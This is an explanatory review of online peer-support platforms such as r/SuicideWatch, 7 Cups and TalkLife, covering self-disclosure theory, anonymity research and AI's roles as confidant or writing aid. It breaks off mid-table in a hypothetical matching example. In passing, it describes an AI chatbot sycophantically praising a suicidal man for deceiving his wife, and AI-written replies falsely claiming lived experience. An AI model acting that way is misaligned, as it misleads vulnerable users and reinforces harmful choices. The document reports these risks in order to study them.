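# Peer Support Platforms and AI: Self-Disclosure, Anonymity and the Risks of AI Emotional Support

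## What peer-support platforms are and where AI enters them

Peer support is help from people who have had the same problem. In mental health, its best-known ancestor is Alcoholics Anonymous. Much of it now takes place online, where strangers write about depression, bereavement or thoughts of suicide and other strangers write back. AI has entered this exchange through large language models (LLMs), the systems behind current chatbots, which learn from large amounts of text to produce fluent replies. Some people confide in a chatbot and never approach a peer. Others read AI-written replies in a community, or use AI to word their own.

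On a peer-support platform, a support seeker discloses a problem and a peer supporter, a non-professional with similar experience, responds. *From Social Network to Peer Support Network* (Rayland and Andrews, 2023) describes the two as equals in a reciprocal relationship, so someone who asks for help one month may give it the next. A supporter's credibility comes from lived experience, meaning first-hand experience of the condition or situation under discussion.

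A therapist's credibility comes from training and a licence. Therapists follow a method, may diagnose, and mostly keep their own troubles out of the conversation, whereas peer supporters routinely talk about theirs. The distinction is not sharp, because peer workers in the United States can now be trained and certified, and Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, can pay for their services, as Lara, Bond and colleagues (2026) explain in *Peer with a P versus a p*. But much of the support on open forums comes from people without such training.

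Peer support also differs from friendship. A peer supporter knows the problem first-hand but may not know the person or their family, whereas a friend knows the person, and usually the family, but may know nothing about the problem. *Mums 4 Mums*, a trial of telephone support for women with postnatal depression, uses a definition in which the supporter is a "created social network member", someone whom a programme or website puts in touch with the seeker because of what they have both been through. The relationship can be short and limited to the shared problem, and what the seeker says need not reach anyone at home.

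### How the platforms work

Online peer support ranges from self-organised groups with little moderation, on Reddit, Discord or WhatsApp, to services that combine a community with professional oversight, according to *I Said Things I Needed to Hear Myself* (2025), a study of peer support in Singapore. A platform's design determines how many people will see a disclosure and who can remove it.

On an open forum, anyone can read and almost anyone can reply. Reddit consists of thousands of topic communities called subreddits, among them r/depression and r/SuicideWatch. Paid administrators govern the site, but volunteer moderators run each subreddit. *Exit, Voice, and Institutional Change in Reddit* (Smith and Hill, 2026) stresses how much latitude these volunteers have. They write the rules, remove posts and ban users, and members do not usually elect them. r/SuicideWatch opened in December 2008.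 By February 2025 it had more than 516,000 members and eight active moderators, or one moderator for about 64,500 members, according to *Interpersonal Theory of Suicide as a Lens to Examine Suicidal Ideation* (Shimgekar, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025). *Meeting Patients Where They're At* (2025), a study of online chaplaincy, points out that with ratios like that, moderators generally cannot respond in real time, even to a suicidal post.

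7 Cups matches a seeker with one volunteer "listener" for a private text chat, and the seeker can browse for listeners by age, gender, country, language, religion or topic, according to eMHIC's *What is 7 Cups?*. In an undated interview, Stanford Impact Labs' *What Would It Take to Provide Evidence-Based Emotional Support at Scale?*, Glen Moriarty, the psychologist who founded the service, put the number of listeners at 564,000. New listeners take a one-hour course, pass a test, practise on a bot that simulates a depressed student, and promise to treat people with dignity and respect. Yao, Zhu and Kraut, who interviewed senior volunteers there, trace the training to active listening (reflecting back what the other person has said) and motivational interviewing (a counselling technique that draws out a person's own reasons to change). 7 Cups is more like a helpline than a mutual-aid group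 in that a listener may not have lived through the seeker's problem, although searching by topic makes it more likely that they have.

TalkLife, an app that dates from 2013, has a feed like a social network's and a professionally trained safety team that, according to TalkLife, monitors the platform around the clock. Members can post anonymously and attach tags such as "bereavement" or "self harm", and other members can choose to blur posts with those tags, as TalkLife's *What moderation settings are available to me?* explains. TalkLife calls itself a peer community and not a crisis service, and unlike r/SuicideWatch, it does not allow members to discuss suicide at all.

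Health charities also run boards. ALZConnected, run by the Alzheimer's Association in the United States, mostly serves people who look after someone with dementia, but it also serves people who have it. The category list beside ALZCModerator6's *New ALZConnected Community Guidelines* shows counts of about 16,800 under supporting someone with dementia and 585 under living with it. Experienced members called Peer Volunteers welcome newcomers and direct them to the right place. According to the Alzheimer's Association's *Purpose of Community*, staff administrators can edit or delete posts, and they answer email during business hours and send urgent concerns to a 24-hour helpline. The British charity Mind has around 20 moderators who work shifts on its board, Side by Side, from 8 a.m. to midnight. They read every post on the main wall, but Mind tells members that they do not read every comment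 or direct message.

### One post and its replies

In a fictional example, a 41-year-old man writes: "I lost my job in March and my wife thinks I still go to work. I park behind the library until five. Some mornings I think she'd be better off without me. I've never told anyone."

Self-disclosure is telling another party personal information, feelings or experiences that they would not otherwise know. Anonymity can make this easier. Suppose a man has used Reddit for years under a name he made up for talking about football. This is pseudonymity, taking part under a lasting invented name with no open tie to one's legal identity. His brother-in-law knows the name, so he opens a throwaway account, a temporary account for one or a few posts that nobody can readily connect with his regular one. With his face and usual name hidden, he writes things he could not say in person. Psychologists call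 this online disinhibition, the tendency to say things online that one would hold back face to face. It can lead people to express hostility as well as fear.

The throwaway account gives him only limited protection. A neighbour who has noticed the car behind the library could identify him by combining the month, the place and the hours. Working out who is behind a pseudonymous account or an anonymised text is called re-identification.

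He posts to r/SuicideWatch, which describes itself as "peer support for anyone struggling with suicidal thoughts". The post will normally appear at once, though subreddits can hold back posts from new accounts until a moderator reviews them. Most people who see it will not reply. Rayland and Andrews cite a rule of thumb that 90 per cent of an online community only reads, while 1 per cent produces most of the content. Researchers from outside the community also download such posts in bulk. *LLUMI* (2026) describes using more than 310,000 pairs of posts and comments from r/SuicideWatch, together with members' votes on the comments, to train an AI writing aid.

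Four people answer him. The first writes, "I did the same for four months. It was shame, not laziness." Help from other people is called social support, and this reply is emotional support (comfort), based on lived experience. The second explains how to claim unemployment benefit and adds the number of a crisis line, which is informational support (facts and advice). The third offers to go through his CV with him that evening, which is instrumental support (practical help or an offer of it). Some researchers use finer categories. *Considerations in Designing Digital Peer Support for Mental Health* lists esteem support (expressing confidence in the person's abilities) and network support (showing that others understand) separately from emotional support.

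The fourth reply is "Grow up and tell her." r/SuicideWatch prohibits tough love and guilt-tripping, and also advises against recommending specific therapies or medications, as Shimgekar and colleagues note. Another member reports the reply and a moderator removes it, perhaps some hours later, when the man may well have already read it.

The same four sentences would get a different response on other platforms. TalkLife would probably remove the post itself. According to TalkLife, the man would then get an automated message with the general category of the violation, and he could ask for more detail in a comment under the deleted post. On 7 Cups, a single listener would see his words, and nobody else could add to or correct that listener's answer. On ALZConnected, he would be off topic.

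### Three roles for AI

Several platforms already use AI to screen posts. TalkLife uses machine-learning classifiers, which sort text into categories, to help predict self-harm. Togetherall, another moderated service, uses software to flag signs of risk or crisis for human moderators, who make every decision. These tools don't write to users. An LLM can talk with a user as a private confidant, write replies in a community, or help a peer supporter write them.

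| | Who reads the disclosure | Who answers | Who is accountable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peers only | Anyone who opens the subreddit | Other members | The member who replies; the moderators for what stays up |
| AI as private confidant | No peer; the company's systems process it, and its staff may have access | The model | The company that runs the chatbot |
| AI as author of replies | Anyone who opens the subreddit, and the model | The model, through a bot's or a member's account | Unsettled between the account holder, the moderators and the model's maker |
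| AI as writing aid | Anyone who opens the subreddit, and the model | A member, with the model's suggestions | Chiefly the member who sends the reply |

As a confidant, the AI replaces the whole community. The man types his four sentences into a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT, as many people now do with their troubles, without opening a throwaway account. He might instead use an AI companion, a chatbot whose main purpose or use is friendship, romance or emotional support. 7 Cups also has its own chatbot, Noni, alongside its human listeners. The man gets an answer within seconds at any hour, but no one can truthfully tell him "I did the same", and no other member is there to object if the answer is bad.

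That last point matters because of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with and validate the user even when that is inaccurate or harmful. If the man adds that his wife is happier not knowing, a sycophantic reply will praise him for protecting her. Repeated use also raises concerns about emotional dependence and social displacement. Emotional dependence means that a user relies on a chatbot for comfort and finds it hard to cut back, and that this reliance causes distress or crowds out other sources of comfort. Social displacement is the hypothesis that hours with an AI reduce well-being by replacing hours with people. This could happen without dependence. The man might be able to give up the chatbot easily, yet still spend evenings with it when he might otherwise have told his wife.

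When an AI writes replies in a community, the exchange stays public. The man still posts to r/SuicideWatch, but a model has written one of the four answers. That answer may come from an account openly labelled as a bot, or from a member who has pasted in a chatbot's text without saying so. Its advice may be sound, but a sentence such as "I sat in that car park too" would be false, and the man can't check it. Readers may also react differently to a supportive message once they learn that an AI wrote it, which is called the label effect.

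A model's reply also has to fit the community. *Follow the Rules (or Not)* (2026) starts from the 42 written rules of five subreddits for recovery from opioid use disorder and keeps those that govern written replies. It adds unwritten norms, which its researchers drew from signals within the communities and from earlier literature. These norms are harder to include in a model's instructions than written rules because somebody has to identify them first.

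AI can help peer supporters write replies, for example when a member wants to answer a post but doesn't know what to say and is afraid of making things worse. *PEERPEN* (Kim, Gong and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that can draft a complete reply from the post or suggest changes to a reply the member has already written, which the member accepts, edits or rejects one by one. 7 Cups gives its listeners a more restricted version. A listener who is stuck can press a button to see a suggested response, but cannot copy and paste it. Such details considerably affect how much of the final message is the supporter's own, and what the recipient can reasonably conclude from it about a stranger's time and attention.

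A supporter who pastes the man's post into a general-purpose AI assistant also sends it to a company that he never chose and may never hear about. Kim and colleagues give this as one reason to build AI assistance into the platform itself, where the community's norms and privacy expectations can govern it.

### What each kind of evidence can establish

Theories of disclosure explain why it might help the man to tell someone, and why a stranger or a machine might be easier to tell, but other research has to test their predictions. Observational studies of posts and replies capture real distress in people's own words. They can establish what people disclose and which replies tend to follow. But people who choose a throwaway account may differ from those who don't, so a difference between the two groups may not come from the account. Shimgekar and colleagues also left out posts that users had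 deleted or moderators had removed, as the ethics of such work suggest, and these may include some of the most desperate or most regretted disclosures. A post also doesn't reveal whether its writer has a diagnosis or how the writer is a month later.

Experiments address self-selection by assigning people to conditions at random. To measure the label effect, for instance, researchers can show everyone the same reply and tell only half of them that an AI wrote it. Any systematic difference then comes from the label. These experiments are artificial, however, since a session may last minutes and participants may have no pressing trouble of their own. Randomised trials that last weeks are closer to ordinary use and can test for changes in loneliness or dependence. They are still poor at detecting rare harms, because a harm that affects one user in 10,000 will probably not occur in a trial with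 1,000.

Surveys can measure how common it is to confide in AI, provided that the sample resembles the population. If heavy users are lonelier, the chatbot may have made them so, or lonely people may have sought it out. Following the same people over time shows which came first, but something else, such as losing a job, could still have caused both.

In safety tests, researchers present a model with scripted or simulated users and grade its replies. These tests can show that a particular version fails under particular conditions, but not how often real users meet those conditions, and the next version may behave differently. Court filings and chat logs from individual deaths can document months of real conversation in detail, but these cases were selected because they ended badly, so they don't provide a rate. What the chatbot contributed to a death usually remains in dispute. Privacy research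 can prove that a method is able to re-identify some pseudonymous writers, but not how many people would bother to use it on the man behind the library.

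## Theories of self-disclosure, support and anonymity

*The Social Sharing of Emotion* reports that people tell someone else about 80 to 95 per cent of their emotional experiences, usually several times over the following days and weeks. The man behind the library is therefore unusual in having told no one for months. Psychologists have theories about why people speak or hold back, what changes when they type to a stranger, and whether telling anyone does them good. Most of these theories predate LLMs, so applying them to an AI listener involves some inference.

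### Why people disclose

Irwin Altman and Dalmas Taylor set out social penetration theory in 1973, comparing a person to an onion. New acquaintances exchange facts from the outer layers, such as their jobs or favourite films, and grow closer as they cover more topics (breadth) and more private matters within each (depth). At each step they weigh the rewards of going further against the drawbacks. Reciprocity sustains the process. When one person admits something private, the other tends to respond with something about equally private, so neither is left much more exposed. If only one of them discloses, the relationship tends to stall.

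The man's post doesn't follow this sequence, because he starts by sharing the innermost layer with readers he has never met. Researchers call this exception the "stranger on the train". People tell a fellow passenger what they would not tell a friend, because they risk little if they don't expect to see the passenger again. Reciprocity can still come afterwards, as when another member answers with a similar confession, "I did the same for four months".

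The main risk of disclosing a stigmatised problem is what other people may think. Anticipated stigma is the expectation that others will judge, reject or devalue you. Chaudoir and Fisher's 2010 disclosure processes model links the outcome of a disclosure to the goals behind it. *Does it matter what your reasons are when deciding to disclose*, a study of disability at work, explains that people with approach goals pursue something they want, such as support or a better relationship, while people with avoidance goals try to prevent something bad, such as rejection. A throwaway account lets the man seek relief without risking the contempt he fears from his wife.

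People are sometimes better off not disclosing distress. An employee who does may get support and adjustments but may also face discrimination, according to *A systematic review of the evidence relating to disclosure of psychological distress*. *Honest, Open, Proud to support disclosure decisions and to decrease stigma's impact* describes a peer-led programme that helps people with mental illness decide whether and how to tell others. It stresses that the programme does not push people to disclose, and that silence can be reasonable in a stigmatising environment. More disclosure is therefore not a good result in itself, although many studies of AI listeners use it as their main outcome.

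### What the screen changes

Suler (2004), in *The Online Disinhibition Effect*, attributed both the candour and the rudeness of online talk to six features of the medium. One is anonymity, which lets people separate what they write from the rest of their lives. Another is invisibility, which has a separate effect because even people who know each other's names can't see each other frown or look bored. Suler compares this to a psychoanalyst sitting behind the patient. Delay also lowers inhibition, because people can post and face the reactions when they are ready.

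Suler's other three features are more speculative. Readers imagine a voice and character for an unseen correspondent, partly from their own wishes and memories, until the exchange feels like talking to themselves (solipsistic introjection). Some people treat life online as a game whose rules stop applying when they switch off the computer (dissociative imagination). Text also hides the usual signs of rank, such as dress and surroundings, so people speak more freely to those in authority.

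Suler calls disinhibition benign when people reveal their fears or show unusual kindness, and toxic when they turn to abuse or threats. The two can be hard to tell apart. Someone who confides very quickly may later feel exposed and ashamed, and intimacy that develops too fast can end the relationship. Suler also argues that the self people show online is no truer than the one they show in person. Someone who is shy in person and outgoing online has both sides.

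In *Online Disinhibition*, Wen and Miura (2023) argue that Suler never defined his terms precisely and that later questionnaires mix up cause and effect. One item asks people whether they find it easier to express their true feelings because the internet is anonymous. Researchers can't use the answers to test whether anonymity has this effect. Wen and Miura also cite a 2019 meta-analysis by Clark-Gordon and colleagues, which found a correlation of only .18 between anonymity and self-disclosure. That corresponds to about 3 per cent of the variation in how much people disclose, and in some studies the correlation was negative. In one study of personal blogs, writers who posted a picture of themselves disclosed more than those who didn't.

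Anonymity can also tie people more closely to a group. Huang and Li (2016), in *The Effect of Anonymity on Conformity to Group Norms in Online Contexts*, pooled 13 articles and found that anonymous people conformed somewhat more to group norms. The average effect size was 0.16 overall and 0.33 for visual anonymity, where people can't see each other. If so, anonymity should make people kinder in a community that expects kindness and nastier in one that rewards cruelty, but a private chat with an AI has no such community.

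The communication researcher Joseph Walther explains online intimacy in almost the opposite way to Suler. In his hyperpersonal model, which dates from 1996, people have more control over what they reveal online than face to face, and this can make online relationships more intimate than comparable offline ones. Walther (2012), in *Theories of Computer Mediated Communication and Interpersonal Relations*, describes four parts of the process:

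- Senders choose which sides of themselves to show.
- The channel gives them time to edit, and they don't have to watch their own or anyone else's body language.
- Receivers fill in what is missing, often with an idealised picture if the first signs are good.
- Feedback strengthens the effect, because a person whom others treat as wise and kind may start to write that way.

The man has read two sentences from the stranger who did the same for four months, and he may already imagine an ideal friend.

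Some evidence supports the individual parts of the model. Walther recorded students' typing as they wrote to someone they believed was a professor, a high-school student or another college student, and found that they edited more for the more desirable partners. In another experiment, people answered questions online as if they were extraverts or introverts. Those who got feedback confirming the role later described themselves as more strongly extraverted or introverted, in line with the role they had played. Walther acknowledges that researchers have done little to test the model as a whole.

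In Suler's account, the man let his guard down, while in Walther's he may have spent an hour getting four sentences right. The post could look the same either way, so inferring someone's state of mind from the text alone is risky.

### Why telling someone might help

Cohen and Wills (1985), in *Stress, Social Support, and the Buffering Hypothesis*, compared two explanations of why people with more support tend to be in better health. Support may benefit everyone, in good times and bad, which is the main-effect model. Or it may mainly protect people who are under stress, which is the buffering model. A simple equation shows the difference:

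symptoms = a + b × stress − c × support − d × (stress × support)

If d is zero, support lowers symptoms by the same amount (c) at every level of stress. If d is positive, one more unit of stress adds b − d × support to a person's symptoms, so stress does less harm to people with more support.

Cohen and Wills reviewed studies published up to 1983 and found evidence for both models. They found main effects in studies that measured how well people were integrated into a large social network, and buffering in studies that measured whether people could get the kind of help their problems called for.

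Support can buffer people against stress at two points. Before they feel stressed, believing that help is available can make a situation look less threatening. Once they are under stress, support can solve the problem, make it seem less important or calm the body's reaction. The help also has to match the need. Cohen and Wills expect information and reassurance about a person's worth to be useful in most kinds of trouble, because stress tends to bring helplessness and self-doubt. Practical help and company suit more specific needs. For example, sympathy won't provide an income to a man who needs one, but telling him "It was shame, not laziness" may help his self-respect.

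*Perceived support, received support, and adjustment to stressful life events* finds that social support buffers stress most consistently when researchers measure whether people *believe* that help is available. People who believe this may get better help when trouble comes, or the belief itself may change how they see the trouble. *Resilience and immunity* adds that one reliable source of help may be enough. A chatbot that answers at any hour could support this belief, whether or not its answers are good.

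James Pennebaker's work on expressive writing suggests that disclosure may help even when nobody responds. In his 1986 study with Sandra Beall, students wrote for 15 minutes on four consecutive days, some about a traumatic experience and others about trivial topics. Those who wrote about both the facts of the trauma and their feelings were in a worse mood straight afterwards, but made fewer visits to the student health centre over the next six months. Pennebaker at first thought that holding back a secret put a strain on the body. Later explanations gave more weight to the insight people gain from turning memories into a coherent account. Joanne Frattaroli's 2006 meta-analysis of 146 experiments found a small average benefit, with a correlation of about .075 between this kind of disclosure and better outcomes.

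People may also benefit from helping others. The psychiatrist Irvin Yalom included altruism among the factors that make group therapy work, because a patient who helps another patient is no longer only someone who needs help. *Identifying Yalom's group therapeutic factors in anonymous mental health discussions on Reddit* (Ferizaj, Lalk and colleagues, 2025) found signs of altruism, hope and group cohesion in a sample of 6,745 highly rated comments, but also shared suffering and harmful ways of coping. The comments can't show whether helping others benefited the people who wrote them. Ferizaj and colleagues note that data on online altruism are limited, and cite evidence from group therapy for obsessive-compulsive disorder, where altruistic behaviour predicted improvement. However, patients who were already recovering may have been more able to help others.

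### Relief without recovery

Bernard Rimé and his colleagues have repeatedly tested the common belief that talking about a bad experience helps people get over it, with discouraging results. In two experiments reported in *Is talking about an emotional experience helpful?* (Zech and Rimé, 2005), people who talked about a negative experience reported more benefit from the session than control participants but did not recover from the experience any better.

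The benefit of talking about an upsetting experience appears to depend on how the listener responds. In *Beyond the myth of venting*, Nils and Rimé (2012) showed participants an upsetting film and then had them talk about it. Some listeners responded with empathy, while others encouraged participants to see the film differently. Only the listeners who encouraged this rethinking brought about emotional recovery, though empathy made participants feel better, less lonely and closer to the listener. Watching a film in a laboratory is much less serious than losing a job, so the result may not fully apply to such events. Temporary relief also has value for someone who has to get through the night.

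People who share an emotional experience don't necessarily want to rethink it. *Intrapersonal, interpersonal and social outcomes of the social sharing of emotion* lists venting and seeking empathy, advice or clarification among their reasons for sharing. Rauers and Riediger (2022), in *Ease of mind or ties that bind*, note that most sharing happens soon after the event, when people typically want validation, and that talking may also revive the memory. According to *Psychosocial consequences of sharing emotions*, people at that stage tend to stand by their first view of what happened. The paper suggests that Pennebaker's method is more likely to prompt rethinking because participants write about traumas from the distant past.

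Talking about problems can also make people feel worse. In 2002 the psychologist Amanda Rose introduced the term co-rumination for when friends repeatedly go over the same problems, speculate about them and dwell on how bad they feel. Children and adolescents who did this more had closer friendships, but also more symptoms of depression and anxiety. When Rose and her colleagues followed young people over six months, co-rumination predicted closer friendships in both sexes and worsening symptoms in girls only. Because co-rumination brings friends closer, they may have little reason to stop.

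### What the theories predict for an AI listener

These theories are relevant to AI because people often respond to computers socially, as Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford found in the 1990s. In one experiment, participants rated the performance of a computer they had worked with more positively when that computer asked for the ratings than when they answered on another computer or on paper, although they denied being polite to a machine. Nass called the finding "computers are social actors". He thought that a few cues, such as language and turn-taking, trigger social habits before people stop to think, even though people don't mistake computers for humans.

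Youngme Moon found in 2000 that people also reciprocate a computer's disclosures, telling it more intimate things when it first gives them some information about itself, such as its technical limits. Such effects may wear off with familiarity, however. Evelien Heyselaar repeated the politeness experiment with desktop computers and reported in 2023 that she no longer found the effect. Chatbots give much stronger social cues, but their users may get used to them too.

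| Theory | Prediction for an AI listener |
|---|---|
| Fear of judgment | More disclosure, because no person is there to think less of the speaker |
| Online disinhibition | More disclosure, since the AI has no face or rank, though it replies at once |
| Social penetration | Fast disclosure but limited closeness, because the AI has no private life to reveal in return |
| Hyperpersonal model | Users idealise the AI, and replies that adapt to them strengthen the effect |
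| Stress buffering | Some protection if users trust that help is there, but little of the benefit of belonging to a network |
| Expressive writing | The listener hardly matters, because the benefit comes from the writing |
| Helping others | A shortfall compared with a peer group, because the AI has no troubles to help with |
| Venting and rethinking | Relief from a sympathetic reply, recovery only if the AI prompts rethinking |
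| Co-rumination | More closeness and more symptoms if the AI will go over the same problem indefinitely |
| Computers are social actors | Users respond much as they would to a person, so all these differences shrink |

The last row complicates the others. If people respond to a chatbot as they would to a person, the chatbot's invented confession might satisfy the expectation of reciprocity, at least until the user remembers that nothing happened to the chatbot. But users might also feel embarrassed again, and those who chose a chatbot to escape judgment could become less candid as it became more lifelike. The prediction about judgment also depends on users believing that no person will read the chat.

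Rimé's findings make how a chatbot replies especially important. A sycophantic model would give the man the validation he wants and leave his view of himself unchanged. A developer could instead design a model to comfort him first and then, once he was ready, ask whether his wife would really be better off without him. An untrained peer may not know how to do this, or may ask the question too soon.

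Several of the predictions could be true at once because they concern different outcomes. The man might tell a chatbot more than he would tell r/SuicideWatch, feel better that evening and still be no closer to telling his wife.

### More disclosure without less stigma

*Disclosure is not destigmatization* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) argues that even if people confide more readily in an AI, it doesn't follow that AI reduces stigma. A man may tell a chatbot everything and still expect as much contempt from his wife as before. He has avoided her judgment without changing it or finding out what it would be. Chen and colleagues call this reduced exposure to judgment "stigma buffering", which is unrelated to the stress buffering of Cohen and Wills. They reserve "stigma reduction" for a real change in attitudes, beliefs or social structures.

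Critics mainly object that many studies measure whether people are willing to disclose to an AI or use one, but not how ashamed they feel or how others treat them. Lucas and colleagues, for example, found that service members reported more symptoms to a virtual interviewer than in the standard post-deployment assessment, but did not directly measure any change in attitudes to mental illness. Surveys show that people who fear judgment are more willing to use AI, but not whether using it reduces that fear. A private conversation with an AI also has no obvious effect on attitudes in the families and workplaces where people face stigma.

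Some chatbots designed to reduce stigma do seem to reduce it. Chen and colleagues cite programs that simulate social contact or present a vulnerable bot for the user to look after. After using such programs, people blamed those with mental illness less and were more willing to help them. The vulnerable bot is also a partial exception to the prediction about helping, since it gives the user something to help. General-purpose models can have the opposite effect on stigma. Researchers have found that they produce negative judgments about people with borderline personality disorder or substance use disorders, so a user may feel at ease with a chatbot that reinforces their shame.

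Chen and colleagues' conceptual argument shows that the evidence for stigma reduction is weak, but it doesn't establish that confiding in AI leaves stigma unchanged. Telling a chatbot might be practice for telling other people, and Chen and colleagues accept that it could make screening or referral easier. It might also relieve just enough pressure for a man to keep saying nothing at home. To find out, researchers would need to ask people how much judgment they expect from others, both before and after several weeks of confiding in AI, and whom they told during those weeks.

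## Observational studies of disclosure and anonymity in human communities

Much of the research on disclosure to online peers uses data from Reddit. An early and much-cited study, *Mental Health Discourse on reddit* (De Choudhury and De, 2014), collected posts from eight subreddits, including r/depression, r/alcoholism, r/socialanxiety and r/SuicideWatch, between 8 November and 28 December 2013. It also collected the comments each post received in its first three days. The analysis covers 20,411 posts with at least one comment, 97,661 comments and 27,102 users. Half the posts had 64 words or fewer, and half the comments had 16 or fewer.

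### What draws votes and replies

De Choudhury and De measured what people wrote about with LIWC, a dictionary that sorts words into categories such as negative emotion, health or first-person pronouns. Their 44 measures were each category's share of a post's words, the post's length, and its numbers of emoticons and question words. They then tested how well these predicted a post's karma (Reddit's term for upvotes minus downvotes) and its number of comments.

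Comment counts are lopsided, because most posts get a few comments and a handful get dozens. Negative binomial regression is designed for such data:

log(μ) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + … + b₄₄x₄₄, with variance = μ + αμ²

Here μ is the expected number of comments, each x is one of the measures, and α allows the counts to vary more than in the simpler Poisson model, where the variance equals the mean. Posts in this dataset had a mean of 5.03 comments and a standard deviation of 7.52, so the variance was about 11 times the mean. A positive b means that posts with higher values of that measure tended to get more comments when the other measures were equal.

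| Posts with more of this | Net votes | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| First-person pronouns | More | More |
| Words about health or relationships | More | More |
| Inhibition words, such as "avoid" or "deny" | Fewer | Fewer |
| Negative emotion | Fewer | More |
| Positive emotion | More | Fewer |
| Length | Fewer | More |

Readers seem to have upvoted short, cheerful posts but replied to unhappy people, so upvotes are a poor measure of support. The man behind the library, who writes about himself, his marriage and his despair, might get few upvotes but several replies.

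The directions of the coefficients in the table are more reliable than their sizes. The intercept for net votes is 20.22, which on the model's usual log scale would mean about 600 million votes for a post that scored zero on every measure. The totals are also inconsistent, since the paper lists 72,236 posts in all but its figure of 247 a day would give only about 12,600 over the 51 days. As a result, readers can't tell from the paper how many people got no reply, and the regressions leave those people out.

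De Choudhury and De classified the comments with a topic model, an algorithm that groups texts by the words that tend to occur together. It produced 20 clusters, and two researchers picked out those that contained support. Emotional support made up 36 per cent, prescriptive advice (such as telling someone to take medication) 32 per cent, instrumental support 19 per cent and informational support 13 per cent. Instrumental support included offers to talk, such as "Feel free to pm me if you ever need" ("pm" means private message). The four shares add up to 100 per cent, so they don't include hostile, dismissive or irrelevant replies.

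### Throwaway accounts

De Choudhury and De identified throwaway accounts by searching for usernames that contained "throw", and found 1,209, or 4.46 per cent of users. Of these, 92 per cent had written at least one post but only 42 per cent had written a comment, so people seem to want more anonymity when asking for help than when giving it. Sixty-one per cent had made only one post or comment.

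Posts from throwaway accounts had 21.2 per cent fewer inhibition words than other posts, which the researchers interpret as greater candour, in line with theories of online disinhibition. The absolute difference is tiny, at 1.30 per cent of the text compared with 1.65 per cent, or less than a quarter of a word in a post of median length. The category is also a doubtful measure of candour. It includes the word "safe", so a frank statement quoted from one post, "i don't feel safe in my own home", counts as inhibited. Other differences are easier to interpret. Throwaway users wrote roughly 15 per cent more words about family and death, and 16 per cent more about friends.

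Posts from throwaway accounts got fewer net votes but more comments than posts from regular accounts. Those comments contained 27 per cent more emotional support and 12 per cent more instrumental support, but less information and prescriptive advice. De Choudhury and De suggest that readers respond to an honest confession. However, they didn't compare throwaway posts with posts from regular accounts that expressed equal distress, so readers may have been responding to greater distress. Readers might also infer from a username like "throwaway" that the post was hard to write.

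Searching usernames for "throw" misses many throwaway accounts. *Even pseudonyms and throwaways delete their Reddit posts* cites Alex Leavitt's 2015 finding that only 40.8 per cent of posts whose writers called their account a throwaway had the term in the username. The missed accounts end up in the comparison group, which probably makes the two groups look more alike than they are.

Pavalanathan and De Choudhury (2015), in *Identity Management and Mental Health Discourse in Social Media*, searched more widely, looking for more spellings and for posts that mentioned the word "throwaway", which one of them checked by hand. In 22 mental-health subreddits, 7.85 per cent of posts came from throwaway accounts, compared with 1.37 per cent in 25 subreddits on other subjects. Some writers gave their reasons. One explained that "my girlfriend knows my regular account", so the person they were hiding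 from was close to them, much like the man's brother-in-law.

The wider search didn't reproduce all the earlier results. Throwaway users wrote fewer health words than regular users, whereas in 2014 they had written about 11 per cent more. Pavalanathan and De Choudhury don't list inhibition words, the main evidence for candour in 2014, among the differences. Throwaway posts were about 31 per cent longer and drew longer replies, but the paper doesn't report that they drew more replies. The researchers state that their findings don't support a causal claim.

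How readers respond to a throwaway account also depends on the community. Tawfiq Ammari and colleagues studied ten years of comments on three parenting subreddits and identified 1,460 throwaway accounts. According to the University of Michigan's *'Throwaway' social profiles may have a place on some platforms* (2019), comments from these accounts were more likely to get a reply than those from permanent accounts and had higher karma scores. In the 2014 study, by contrast, throwaway posts had lower karma scores. Ammari says parents often use a throwaway account to find out how people will react to a subject, then switch to their regular account once they feel safe.

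Anonymity may matter most when the stigma is severe. Andalibi, Haimson and colleagues (2016) found in *Understanding Social Media Disclosures of Sexual Abuse* that men were significantly more likely than women to use throwaway accounts when posting about sexual abuse. The researchers suggest that moderators and members who want to help should pay attention to such accounts.

Anonymity can also help the people who reply. In *Social Support, Reciprocity, and Anonymity in Responses to Sexual Abuse Disclosures*, Andalibi, Haimson and colleagues (2018) examined comments on posts about abuse and found that throwaway accounts were more likely to comment on posts by other throwaway accounts. Anonymous commenters could share their own experiences of abuse in return, the reciprocity that social penetration theory describes. Their comments were no more likely to be aggressive or unsupportive than those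 from regular accounts. This fits the idea that anonymous people follow their group's norms, since these groups expect kindness. Moderators may also have deleted some of the worst comments before researchers could collect them.

### When more detail brings fewer replies

Lee, Rajtmajer and colleagues (2022), in *Effects of Online Self-Disclosure on Social Feedback During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, reached a less encouraging conclusion about disclosure. They studied 2,399 posts and 29,851 comments from r/COVID19_support, a subreddit that opened in February 2020. They read every post and recorded whether the writer wanted information, emotional support or both. They also counted how many of 11 kinds of personal detail each post contained, such as age, job, location or health. They then used a language model to identify the support in the comments.

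Among people who wanted information, each additional kind of detail they gave was associated with a 4.61 percentage point increase in the share of comments that provided it. Among people who wanted emotional support, giving more detail was not significantly associated with the share of comments that offered it. For each additional kind of detail, these people received about 10 per cent fewer comments, from about 9 per cent fewer people, but the comments were about 38 characters longer.

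The evidence for fewer comments is weaker than the reported p-value of below 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ suggests. Lee and colleagues used a Poisson model for these counts, which greatly overstates the certainty of the result if comments on r/COVID19_support were spread about as unevenly as those in the 2014 data. The relationship may still be real, but it should be tested with a model that allows for more variation than a Poisson model does.

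The result also contradicts the 2014 study less than it seems to, because the two studies measured different things. Lee and colleagues counted facts about the writer, not feelings. Among people who gave personal details, they found that those seeking emotional support got a larger share of emotional replies if they used more first-person pronouns and less positive or neutral language, which agrees with the 2014 pattern. One possible explanation for the fall in comments is that many readers share the writer's fear, but fewer share their city, age and job. Readers who don't recognise the situation may leave the reply to someone else.

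### From correlation to cause

None of these studies can show whether a supportive comment changes what happens to the person who receives it, because people in deeper trouble may get different comments and may also be more likely to get worse. Researchers try to address this with matching methods, which compare people who were similar before the comment arrived.

A common approach is to estimate a propensity score, the probability that someone with a given history would receive a certain kind of comment:

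e(x) = P(comment received | history x)

The history might include what the person had written about, how often they posted and how many replies they usually got. Researchers group people with similar scores into strata. Within each stratum, they compare those who received the comment with those who didn't, then average the differences across strata, giving larger strata more weight.

In a hypothetical study, 400 people receive an encouraging comment and 400 do not, and researchers count how many later post about suicide.

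| | With the comment | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Milder distress | 30 of 300 (10%) | 12 of 100 (12%) |
| Severe distress | 40 of 100 (40%) | 126 of 300 (42%) |
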